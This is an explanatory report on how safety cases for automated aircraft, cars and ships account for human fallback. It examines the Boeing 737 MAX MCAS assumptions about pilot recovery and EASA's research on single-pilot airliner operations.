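# Autonomy without the possibility of human intervention: oversight and safety cases for aircraft, cars, ships and rockets

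## What human oversight and human fallback mean in a safety argument

Human oversight of an automated machine is all the ways people direct, limit, monitor and answer for what it does. In aircraft, cars and ships, the most familiar form is a person at the controls who takes over when something breaks. Designers and regulators have long counted on that person when they judged a machine safe enough to carry passengers or share a road. Software now does more of the flying, driving and navigating, and for some machines nobody, on board or elsewhere, can correct an error before it kills someone. Approving such a machine requires other reasons to believe it is safe, and it requires working out how much the person at the controls contributed to safety.

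### Oversight, intervention and fallback

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which assigned people monitor a system and intervene to reduce risk. It divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight catches a single bad output before it does harm, systemic oversight examines behaviour over many uses and leads to redesign or retraining, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. On an airliner, the crew would provide real-time oversight, the engineers who study data from the whole fleet would provide systemic oversight, and the authority that can ground the aircraft type would provide compliance oversight.

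Intervention is a narrower term for an action by a person, during operation, that changes or stops what the machine is doing. Gaube and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include retraining a system. The narrow sense is more useful for a vehicle in motion, because redesigning the system after a crash protects only later passengers.

A machine can therefore be under human oversight even when nobody is able to intervene in it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives the example of electricity grids, where software balances loads within milliseconds, too fast for people to take part, but people still choose the limits within which it acts. Drawing on recent international standards, the paper also concludes that greater autonomy in infrastructure is acceptable only where people can interrupt the system and take control in time. These two positions are hard to reconcile,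 because a grid that fails in milliseconds will fail before anyone can take control. The constraints that engineers built in beforehand protect the grid instead. European law leaves room for this, since Article 14 of the AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems but the law does not forbid fully automated operation.

A human fallback is a person whom the safety argument relies on to recover when the automation fails. A passenger who can reach an emergency stop button can intervene, but is a fallback only if the designers needed the passenger's help to show that the vehicle was safe.

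### The safety case

Designers show this in a safety case, a document that gives a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The law firm Sidley describes the method in much the same words in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), on a draft UN regulation for automated driving, and contrasts it with a single fixed performance threshold that every vehicle would have to meet.

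Engineers call the stated environment the operational design domain, meaning the conditions of place, weather, traffic, speed and so on in which a system is designed to work. Standard J3016, published by the engineering society SAE International (2021), defines the usual vocabulary of driving automation and gives the example of a vehicle designed to run only on one military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Evidence gathered under those conditions does not support any claim about the same vehicle at night.

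A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence. For example, the claim that an aircraft can safely fly an approach on autopilot may depend on the claim that the crew will recover if the autopilot fails. Gaube and colleagues list five preconditions for successful human oversight: the relevant information must be available, the person must notice it, they must interpret it correctly, they must have the authority and skill to act, and an effective action must exist in that situation. Recovery fails if any of these is missing. A safety case that records only that a trained pilot will be present probably leaves most of these preconditions unaddressed. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

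Safety arguments often define "safe enough" by comparison, so human performance can remain the benchmark even when no human is in the vehicle. The regulatory test of an equivalent level of safety requires a new arrangement to be at least as safe as the one it replaces. The UN draft applies a similar test to roads, requiring an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (2026) reports nearly the same requirement in China's mandatory standard, which is due to take effect in July 2027.

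### Why nobody can step in

People say that no human can intervene in a machine when they mean quite different things.

Sometimes the design gives nobody a means to intervene. Passengers in a driverless shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals may see a danger and have ample time to act, but they have no controls to use. Designers may choose this deliberately. SAE International notes that a highly automated vehicle can be built to block a human takeover because doing so lowers the risk of a crash.

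In other cases a person has the means to intervene but not the time. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and a radio signal needed about eleven to reach Earth. Controllers had the equipment to send the spacecraft commands, but by the time they learned that the descent had begun, the rover had been on the ground for about four minutes.

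Human intervention can be impossible because the person cannot be reached or cannot act. An uncrewed aircraft may have a lost link, meaning that the radio connection through which its remote pilot commands it has failed. No command then gets through, even if the aircraft has hours of fuel left and a full set of remote controls. An aircraft is in much the same position if its only pilot faints.

These situations require different evidence. Where there are no controls, the designers have to show that the automation can handle every situation it can encounter, because no one can take over if it fails. Where time is short, they have to compare how long the danger takes to develop with how long a person takes to respond. A lower speed or an earlier warning may make intervention possible again. Where contact can fail, they need to know how often it fails and, above all, whether it tends to fail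 at the same time as the machine.

That last question concerns common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition disables both a system and its backup. An electrical fault could shut down an aircraft's flight computer and its radio together, leaving the remote pilot unable to intervene just when needed. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, counts any set of failures that the maker cannot show to be independent as a single failure. The same rule applies to an independent monitor, the usual replacement for a watching human. This is a separate system that checks the main one during operation and can override it or shut it down. If both rely on the same faulty sensor, the monitor adds little protection.

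### Tasks, not aircraft

A single machine can be in several of these situations at once, depending on which of its functions fails. This is one reason to distrust the phrase "autonomous aircraft". The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the position that designers automate specific tasks, not the aircraft as a whole, and that the broader phrase is a poor basis for setting requirements or choosing a method of approval.

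The FAA sorts the automation of each task into four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot perform the task. Supervised automation performs the task while the pilot watches, ready to correct the automation or take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while it operates, but it may not work in all conditions, and the pilot performs the task when it doesn't. Autonomous automation performs the task without supervision, and the pilot has no means of performing it.

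An aircraft might balance the fuel between its tanks with no manual control, hold its altitude with an autopilot that the pilot must watch, and leave the choice of runway to the pilot. The fuel system has to respond correctly in every possible operating condition, since nobody can step in. The autopilot has to make its errors visible and let the pilot take over promptly. Choosing a runway safely depends mostly on the pilot's training and information. Calling the whole aircraft autonomous, or not autonomous, would not determine any of these requirements. The FAA thinks even "navigation" may be too broad a category, and may need splitting into smaller tasks before anyone can say what the automation and the pilot must each be able to do.

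The FAA acknowledges a weakness in this method. The pilot has to manage all the automated tasks together, and their combined complexity can itself become a serious risk because it makes the aircraft's behaviour hard to predict in time to intervene. An assessment that approved each task separately could miss this risk.

Road engineers independently reached a similar position. SAE International assigns its levels of automation to individual features, so one car can have a lane-keeping aid at one level and a traffic-jam system at another. Its committee also avoids the term "autonomous vehicle", partly because it prefers to name the task that is automated, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explained.

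### Who recovers: SAE Levels 3 and 4

The SAE scale runs from Level 0, no driving automation, to Level 5, a system that can drive anywhere a person could. Up to Level 2, a human driver supervises constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain. The important boundary for a safety case is between Levels 3 and 4.

A Level 3 system still relies on a person to take over. When a component fails, or the car is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, the system issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person resumes control. That person need not watch the road but must be able to respond, just as people can respond to a fire alarm without listening for it. A Level 4 system must bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without human help. This is the safest stable state the system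 can reach when it cannot continue. SAE International gives the example of a driverless car that has a failure in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, parks at the side of the road and summons help. The UN rules of 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition" for the minimal risk condition, in an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

The levels differ in whether the system can do this every time. Some Level 3 cars can pull over on their own when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they remain at Level 3 because they would still need the person on a road without a shoulder. If the person never responds, the vehicle may brake to a halt in its lane. SAE International treats this as damage limitation by the vehicle, not as a proper fallback by the driving system.

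Several seconds may also be too little time for a driver to take over. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System* (Brewer, Becker and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety regulator, reviewed research on drivers' response times. After less than an hour of automated driving, drivers in simulators took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than when driving manually. A separate study of lane-departure warnings indicated that a disengaged driver may take about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning sound or vibration. Other studies suggested that drivers need on the order of ten seconds to return their attention to the road, during which a car at 110 kilometres per hour travels about 300 metres. A fast first movement of the wheel is weak evidence of recovery if the driver does not yet know what is happening.

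Level 4 vehicles may still rely on people for help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere provides information the vehicle requests or approves a path, but does not steer it. In SAE International's example, a car stops before a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The assistant is not a human fallback as long as the car can wait safely for a response, because an unanswered request delays the passengers but does not undermine the safety argument.

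The SAE and FAA schemes do not match exactly. A Level 4 car may keep its steering wheel, and a passenger may be free to use it, whereas the FAA reserves "autonomous" for tasks that the pilot has no means to perform. The idea of a minimal risk condition is also harder to apply to aircraft. A car can usually stop within seconds, but an aeroplane in flight can stop only by landing, and to land it the automation must still be able to do most of the work of flying.

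### The credit a fallback earns

Safety engineers say that an argument "takes credit" for a fallback when it allows the equipment to fail more often because someone is there to recover. Suppose flight software fails dangerously once in a million hours, and pilots recover from 99 of every 100 such failures. Accidents then occur once in 100 million hours. In general, the accident rate is *f* × (1 − *r*), where *f* is the rate of dangerous failures and *r* is the share from which people recover. To keep the same accident rate without pilots, the software could fail dangerously only once in 100 million hours, a hundredth as often as before.

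| Failures from which pilots recover | Accidents, if software fails once in a million hours | Software failures allowed, for one accident in 100 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 99 in 100 | 1 in 100 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |
| 90 in 100 | 1 in 10 million hours | 1 in 10 million hours |
| 50 in 100 | 1 in 2 million hours | 1 in 50 million hours |
| None | 1 in 1 million hours | 1 in 100 million hours |

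The factor of a hundred also applies to the amount of evidence needed. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in a given number of hours, on average, takes about three times that many hours of operation without a failure. For one failure in a million hours, that is three million hours, which a thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would complete in one year. For one failure in 100 million hours, the same fleet would need a century.

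In airliner certification, the credit for human intervention enters through the way engineers grade a failure, and safety arguments seldom show it as an explicit multiplication. The FAA's system design guidance defines severity classes partly by what the crew can cope with. A major failure significantly raises the crew's workload or reduces safety margins. A hazardous one may burden them so heavily that nobody can rely on them to perform their tasks accurately. A catastrophic one kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The tolerated frequency falls from about one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure to one in ten million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. If engineers grade a failure as major because they expect the pilots to handle it, but it would destroy the aircraft without them, relying on the pilots allows the failure to occur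 10,000 times as often.

The FAA requires designers to assume that any single element can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is, and no such failure may be catastrophic. Better components alone would therefore not make up for the loss of the crew. A design that relied on the crew to meet this rule will often need a second, independent means of recovery once they are gone.

Carmakers grade failures under ISO 26262, the international safety standard for vehicle electronics. Engineers rate how severe the harm from a failure could be, how often the vehicle is in situations where the failure would matter, and how well the driver or others could avoid the harm, which the standard calls controllability. These ratings together set an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. A potentially fatal failure in a common driving situation is rated B if it is simple to control, C if it is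 normally controllable, and D if it is difficult or impossible to control. "Normally controllable" means that at least 90 percent of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm, according to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*. Brewer and colleagues found no clear guidance in the standard on how to rate controllability at Levels 4 and 5. They chose the worst rating for both, reasoning that such a vehicle might have no steering wheel and that no rule required its maker to fit another system that could compensate.

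The safety argument depends on the recovery rate, and an average rate can mislead badly. Suppose pilots recover from every easy failure and half of the hard ones. They then recover from at least 99 in 100 failures overall only if no more than two in 100 are hard. If twenty in 100 are hard, ten in 100 end in accidents, which is ten times the rate the safety case claims. If all failures are hard and one occurs every million hours, an accident happens every two million hours, so pilots reduce the accident rate by a factor of two instead of the claimed 100.

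As automation improves, the failures that remain tend to be the ones pilots find harder to recover from. Suppose engineers eliminate all the easy failures in the earlier example, leaving only the twenty hard ones. The software now fails once in five million hours instead of once in a million, but accidents still occur once in ten million hours, because the hard failures caused all of them. Pilots are as skilled as before but now recover from only half of the failures. Applying the old recovery rate of 90 percent to the new software would wrongly predict one accident in 50 million hours.

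Automation can also make it harder for a human to take over. Brewer and colleagues describe how a system may compensate for a worsening condition, such as a loss of grip or a steady pull to one side, so that the driver notices it only after taking over. The driver may also not know which functions have switched off and which still work. According to the FAA, pilots who routinely rely on automation may lack practice in the tasks they must perform when it fails.

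People sometimes intervene wrongly and cause accidents that the automation would have avoided, and removing the person removes those accidents too. But pilots also deal with situations that no designer foresaw. The formula covers only failures that somebody thought to count, so it omits this part of the pilots' contribution, and a replacement built to match the formula would not provide it. The balance between these harms and benefits will differ from machine to machine. The evidence is lopsided because accidents are investigated, whereas a good recovery may leave no record.

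The recovery rate is often the least examined number in the argument. The FAA acknowledges in its 2025 framework that traditional methods of assessing system failures do not consider how much pilots vary in behaviour and performance. Congress had already raised this problem in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, and the FAA's revised guidance of August 2024 therefore puts more emphasis on manufacturers documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond.

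## The Boeing 737 MAX and the assumption that pilots would recover

Congress passed the 2020 Act after two crashes of a new airliner, the Boeing 737 MAX. In October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta. In March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 346 people on board the two aircraft died. On both flights, software pushed the nose down in response to a false sensor reading, and Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that the pilots would stop it. After an 18-month investigation by congressional staff, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) listed faulty assumptions about pilots' responses among the causes, alongside design flaws and management failures at Boeing and the FAA.

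### What the software did

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. During early design work, Boeing found that these engines tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft was flying at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. Boeing changed the aircraft's shape slightly and added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to counter this pitch-up.

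*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the measured angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. When the measured angle fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from either one was enough to trigger MCAS.

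Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the measured angle was still high five seconds later. This was reasonable when the sensor worked, because the aircraft really was still close to a stall. But a broken sensor's reading might never fall, so each correction gave the pilots only five seconds before MCAS acted again. They could end the cycle by setting two cutout switches, which disconnected the stabiliser's electric motor. That also disabled their own electric trim, so they then had to move the stabiliser by hand.

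### How Boeing graded the hazard

Boeing's engineers considered the possibility that MCAS might wrongly move the stabiliser to its limit. They graded this hazard as "major" in normal flight, two grades below catastrophic. The grade depended on how pilots would respond. According to the NTSB, Boeing reasoned that pilots would readily notice the heavier control column, the change in flight path or the turning trim wheel, and could level the aircraft with the column or the trim. If the stabiliser kept moving, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the existing procedure, which included using the cutout switches.

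The FAA's flight test guide supported this reasoning by telling manufacturers to assume that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy control forces. Accounts differ on how many seconds Boeing allowed for pilots to respond. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* gives three, while CBS News, reporting the House committee's findings, gives about four.

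The grade determined whether the design could rely on one sensor, as well as how often the failure was allowed to occur. The FAA does not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, so a design in which one bad sensor could destroy the aircraft should not have passed. Boeing graded the same failure as major because it expected the pilots to recover, so the rule did not prevent it from relying on one sensor, with the pilots as the second layer of protection.

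Boeing tested pilots' responses in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots felt the column grow heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study their response to the movement whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a sensor failure. The pilots therefore faced none of the other warnings that a false angle-of-attack reading sets off. These include the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing also did not examine repeated MCAS activations, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

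The sensor failure that required the pilots to intervene therefore also made it harder for them to do so. This is close to a common-cause failure, because the same fault impaired the crew, who were the backup. Boeing could not have found this problem by testing the stabiliser movement alone.

### What the crews faced

A different Lion Air crew encountered the same fault on the flight before the accident. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker vibrated throughout the flight. The crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain set the cutout switches, then restored power to the motor, and the problem returned almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed by hand until they landed.

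The captain reported the airspeed and altitude alerts to an engineer, but the aircraft flew again with the same fault. Indonesian investigators later found that the sensor had been miscalibrated during maintenance and concluded that Lion Air should have grounded the aircraft, DW reported.

On flight 610 the captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm the altitude and, later, the speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive for almost two minutes until they retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots countered each movement with electric trim, but only partly for the last few.

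On Ethiopian 302, the left angle-of-attack sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right. The NTSB later concluded that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. The stick shaker activated, the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the crew received a general caution alert. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds after it stopped, the captain trimmed the nose partly back up. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them.

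The aircraft was still out of trim, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim, which suggests that the crew had restored power to the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS activated again and the aircraft began its final dive.

The three crews responded in different ways. None responded as Boeing had assumed, the NTSB found, and that includes the crew who landed safely.

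### The ten-second test

Boeing had evidence against its assumption long before the crashes. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the condition "catastrophic". CBS News reported that six internal Boeing documents recorded the result over several years, but the company told neither the FAA nor the airlines. House investigators called this inexcusable but acknowledged that no rule required Boeing to disclose the result, according to Business Jet Traveler.

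A single simulator session with one pilot cannot establish how long an airline crew would take to respond. The pilot was also using an early version of the software. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* explains that Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser further and to act in more flight conditions. The test was therefore an uncertain guide to the final design, but its result was hardly reassuring and was a strong reason to run a proper trial with ordinary pilots.

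Accounts differ on what Boeing did after expanding the software. Aviation Week reports that Boeing did not re-run its safety assessments, but the NTSB records that, after a change in March 2016, Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator and left the grade unchanged. Even by the NTSB's account, Boeing never tested how the accompanying alerts would affect the crew.

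Slow reactions were only part of the problem. NDTV reported that both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond. On Ethiopian 302, the captain's first trim input came about twelve seconds after the first nose-down movement began. All three aircraft stayed in the air after the first activation. Two crashed after further activations, when their crews had either not found the remedy or not kept it in place. A realistic reaction time would have improved Boeing's assessment, but it would not have shown that pilots could work out what was wrong.

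### Could better-trained crews have recovered?

A common reply, which has serious support, is that the aircraft was recoverable and the crews mishandled it. One crew recovered from the same fault before Boeing had explained MCAS to pilots. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the NTSB, in comments on the Ethiopian investigation, wrote that following existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". The French accident investigation agency also asked for a fuller analysis of the crew's performance (BEA, 2023).

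The Ethiopian crew also had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA ordered a flight manual change describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructing pilots to leave the cutout switches set for the rest of the flight. The recorder data suggest that the Ethiopian pilots restored power to the motor, contrary to that instruction.

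Regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's revised written guidance but did not require formal training in its use, Aviation Week notes. The Ethiopian crew remembered and used the cutout switches while the stick shaker was vibrating and the instruments disagreed, but the aircraft then needed constant force to hold level. They failed at a later and harder point than the one Boeing's simulator tests had examined.

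Pilots at other airlines, and in aircraft not made by Boeing, have also had difficulty diagnosing a fault amid many warnings. The NTSB compares the 737 MAX accidents to the loss of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, in 2009. French investigators concluded that the sequence of failure messages had not helped that crew identify that the airspeed probes were blocked.

The stronger objection to the reply is that showing a crew could have recovered does not show that crews would recover often enough to justify the grade. If pilots recovered from this failure 99 times in 100, the chance of losing two or more aircraft in three such flights would be about one in 3,400. This rough calculation treats the flights as independent and assumes that no other crews handled the same fault without reporting it. Still, the record gives little support for a high recovery rate.

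Better training might have raised that rate considerably. If so, the training was part of the safety case, and Boeing needed evidence that pilots at every airline flying the MAX would receive and retain it. Boeing instead assumed that crews would follow trained procedures, although most did not know that MCAS existed.

### What the FAA has required since

In September 2019 the NTSB asked the FAA to make Boeing reconsider every MAX safety assessment that assumed pilots would act immediately and correctly, taking account of all the alerts they might face. It asked for the same review of every other airliner type certified in the United States. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions, write those methods into its certification rules, and require cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A joint FAA and industry study had already found in 2002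 that there was no way to estimate the probability of human error in operating a particular design.

Congress turned much of this into law. The 2020 Act, whose provisions appear in notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation § 44704*, required the FAA to carry out the recommendation on other airliners within a year. The FAA also had to require realistic pilot response times in safety assessments of significant design changes, and to begin an expert review of the assumptions that it and manufacturers relied on. The review had to cover failures that trigger several conflicting alerts at once.

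The Act's strictest provision bars the FAA from certifying a new or changed airliner type unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, supported by tests or analysis and consistent with expert consensus. According to the legal text in PolicyRisk's *§44743 Pilot Training Requirements*, the bar takes effect only on the day after the FAA issues rules based on the expert review. The Act lets the FAA decide which of the review's recommendations need rules, so the agency largely controls when the bar takes effect.

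The FAA now looks more closely at manufacturers' assumptions about pilots' response times, and since late 2021 it has included airline pilots with varying levels of experience in its evaluations of training needs, according to its *Certification Reform Efforts*.

Methods for testing assumptions about pilots are still developing, partly through the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body. GAMA has sent two reports to regulators in the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) covers predicting crew errors, and *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) covers choosing pilots for tests. The choice of pilots matters because a manufacturer's test pilots may recover from failures that a less experienced crew could not handle.

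Changes to the aircraft are further along. In August 2026 the FAA (2026) approved the smallest MAX, the MAX 7, after requiring updates to its flight-control software and crew alerts. On 20 October it certified the MAX 10, the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 Act (CAPA, *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10*, 2026). By October 2029, existing MAX aircraft must have a system for handling false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings (AVweb, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). These changes should make a sensor failure less dangerous and less distracting for the crew, however quickly they react.

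The wider rules are changing more slowly on this point. In June 2026 the FAA proposed a broad update of its airliner design standards. The changes described in AVweb's *FAA Proposes Part 25 Certification Updates* cover matters such as cabin interiors, oxygen and engine controls, but include no new standard for pilot response.

A safety case that relies on pilots to recover has to include evidence that they can, just as it would for a claim about a sensor. For MCAS, that would have meant simulating the whole failure for ordinary airline pilots without warning them, including the stick shaker, the conflicting instruments and the repeated nose-down movements, and counting how many lost control. Boeing's simulator tests supported only the claim that pilots could counter a moving stabiliser when nothing else was wrong.

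## Europe's study of airliners flown by one pilot

On both 737 MAX flights that crashed, two pilots shared the work of flying, diagnosing the fault and talking to air traffic control. Aircraft manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider airliners with only one pilot at the controls for part or all of a flight. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the Dutch aerospace centre NLR to study whether such flights could be as safe as flights with two pilots, and published the final reports in June 2025. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate that they would be as safe.

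### Two concepts

European rules require two pilots for commercial flights in jets and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats. On the longest flights, airlines add a third or fourth pilot, so that two can stay at the controls while the others sleep. The study's first concept, extended minimum-crew operations, is meant to reduce the need for these extra pilots. Two pilots would handle take-off and landing, but during the cruise one would fly alone for about two and a half hours at a time while the other rested. In the second concept, single-pilot operations, the cockpit would have only one pilot from take-off to landing.

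Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under a procedure called controlled rest, one pilot may nap for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to recover before taking control. Single-pilot cruise would roughly triple the time a pilot spends alone at the controls. The second pilot would still be aboard as a fallback, but might be asleep. On a flight with only one pilot aboard, the fallback would have to be automation or someone on the ground.

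### How NLR studied them

The researchers described how two pilots handle 25 situations, from a routine radio call to an engine fire, then worked out how each would change if one pilot were resting. They drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey and two simulator experiments. The survey ran for four weeks in late 2023 through European airlines and pilot unions and produced 6,300 usable responses (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024, *Report on pilot incapacitation management*).

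*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) covered nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) covered five crews in an A320 simulator, where the resting pilots could really sleep. Both experiments were too small to estimate how often anything would go wrong.

There is less evidence on single-pilot flights. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) relies on existing research and on current practice in small aircraft, and includes no new experiments.

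### If the lone pilot is incapacitated

A pilot who faints or has a seizure while alone leaves nobody in control. Roelen and colleagues estimate how often a pilot would be suddenly and completely incapacitated. They base the lower estimates on deaths from heart and circulatory disease in the general population and the upper ones on hospital admissions, with an adjustment for pilots' better health.

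| Pilot's age | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25–44 | 1 in 880 million hours | 1 in 17 million hours |
| 45–54 | 1 in 88 million hours | 1 in 1.9 million hours |
| 55–64 | 1 in 17 million hours | 1 in 1 million hours |

Records of actual events are no more precise. Roelen and colleagues cite the same study of US airline pilots in the 1990s in two chapters, but give the rate of medical incapacitation as up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours in one and up to 0.45 per 10 million in the other.

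Current medical standards rely heavily on the second pilot. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends a "1 percent rule", which allows a 1 percent chance per year that a pilot will be incapacitated, or about one in a million per hour. The rule depends on a second pilot reducing the risk a thousandfold, to the one in a billion per hour that regulators tolerate for catastrophic failures. Without a second pilot, something else has to reduce the risk by the same factor.

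In US accident records from the 1980s, the other pilot recovered the aircraft in all 51 cases of pilot incapacitation on scheduled airline flights. On charter and similar flights, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on aircraft with one pilot. But 51 recoveries without a failure establish with 95 percent confidence only that the second pilot succeeds at least 94 percent of the time. The thousandfold reduction also depends on the small share of a flight spent near the ground, where a slow handover is most dangerous.

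The survey suggests that milder problems are far more common. On average, pilots reported taking over from a partly or subtly incapacitated colleague once every 1,700 flight hours, and from a totally incapacitated one once every 10,000. These rates are probably too high for medical emergencies alone. Respondents counted fatigue and stomach upsets, chose whether to take part, and sometimes gave extreme answers that raised the average.

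Whatever replaces the second pilot has to notice incapacitation as quickly as that pilot would. In a 1971 simulation of subtle incapacitation, the other pilot noticed after 90 seconds on average, and always within four minutes. Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that can detect every form of incapacitation. Sensors that respond quickly tend to raise false alarms, and making them less sensitive can delay a warning by minutes. Eye trackers may fail when the light changes or the pilot wears sunglasses. European privacy law also restricts medical monitoring.

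Boeing already offers a system that alerts the crew when nobody has touched certain controls for a set time. But a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch them for long periods during the cruise. Cabin crew could visit every 15 minutes, but a pilot who collapsed just after a visit would go undiscovered for almost 15 minutes, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew.

How good the detector must be depends on how serious engineers consider its failure. Roelen and colleagues classify a missed incapacitation during single-pilot cruise as major, which means it may happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Sudden and complete incapacitation is rarer than that. If the limit applies to cases that go unnoticed, an aircraft would therefore meet it for sudden and complete incapacitation even without a detector. To meet it for the subtler cases in the survey, a detector could miss no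 more than about one in 60.

A lone pilot who collapsed while landing could cause a catastrophe. At the upper estimate of how often older pilots are suddenly incapacitated, a detector would therefore have to catch all but about one in 1,000 cases, and the aircraft would have to recover without the pilot each time. As with MCAS, the severity grade depends on what happens after the failure. In single-pilot cruise, the autopilot must keep the aircraft safe and the resting pilot must wake and take over.

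A sudden loss of cabin pressure could disable both pilots, a common-cause failure. At 35,000 feet a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, in which the resting pilot would have to wake, understand the alarm and put on a mask. Two alert pilots can also fail to respond in time, as a Helios Airways crew did in 2005. Some aircraft can now descend automatically when cabin pressure falls, which would help with one or two pilots at the controls.

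### Falling asleep and waking up

Four of the five pilots flying alone in the A320 experiment reported high levels of fatigue. Zon and Roelen present this as 80 percent of crews, which makes the evidence sound stronger than it is. The pilots had slept less than four hours on average before arriving at three in the morning, and they could not have coffee or snacks during the experiment. Some long-haul flights are just as tiring, but the experiment cannot show how much of the fatigue came from flying alone.

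Pilots also fall asleep in two-pilot cockpits. Fatigue was the most common form of incapacitation or impairment in the survey, reported in 1,619 of 4,161 usable answers. Single-pilot cruise might reduce it by giving pilots more chances to sleep in a bed or reclined seat, but Zon and Roelen could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

A resting pilot who has just woken may be a poor fallback. Sleep inertia, the grogginess and impaired thinking that follow waking, can last up to 35 minutes. To measure its effect, Fischer and colleagues planned to have ten crews each handle an engine fire twice, once soon after the resting pilot woke and once much later. They could recruit only five crews, and each flew only once.

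Three of these crews faced the fire about four minutes after the researchers interrupted the rest period. They released the first fire extinguisher after 1.2 minutes on average, compared with 1.0 minutes for the two crews whose rest had ended normally. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to help, so the captain did both jobs. No pilot whose sleep the researchers recorded had woken from deep sleep, and news of an airport closure had roused the woken pilots before the fire began. The similar times are therefore weak evidence that newly woken pilots can cope.

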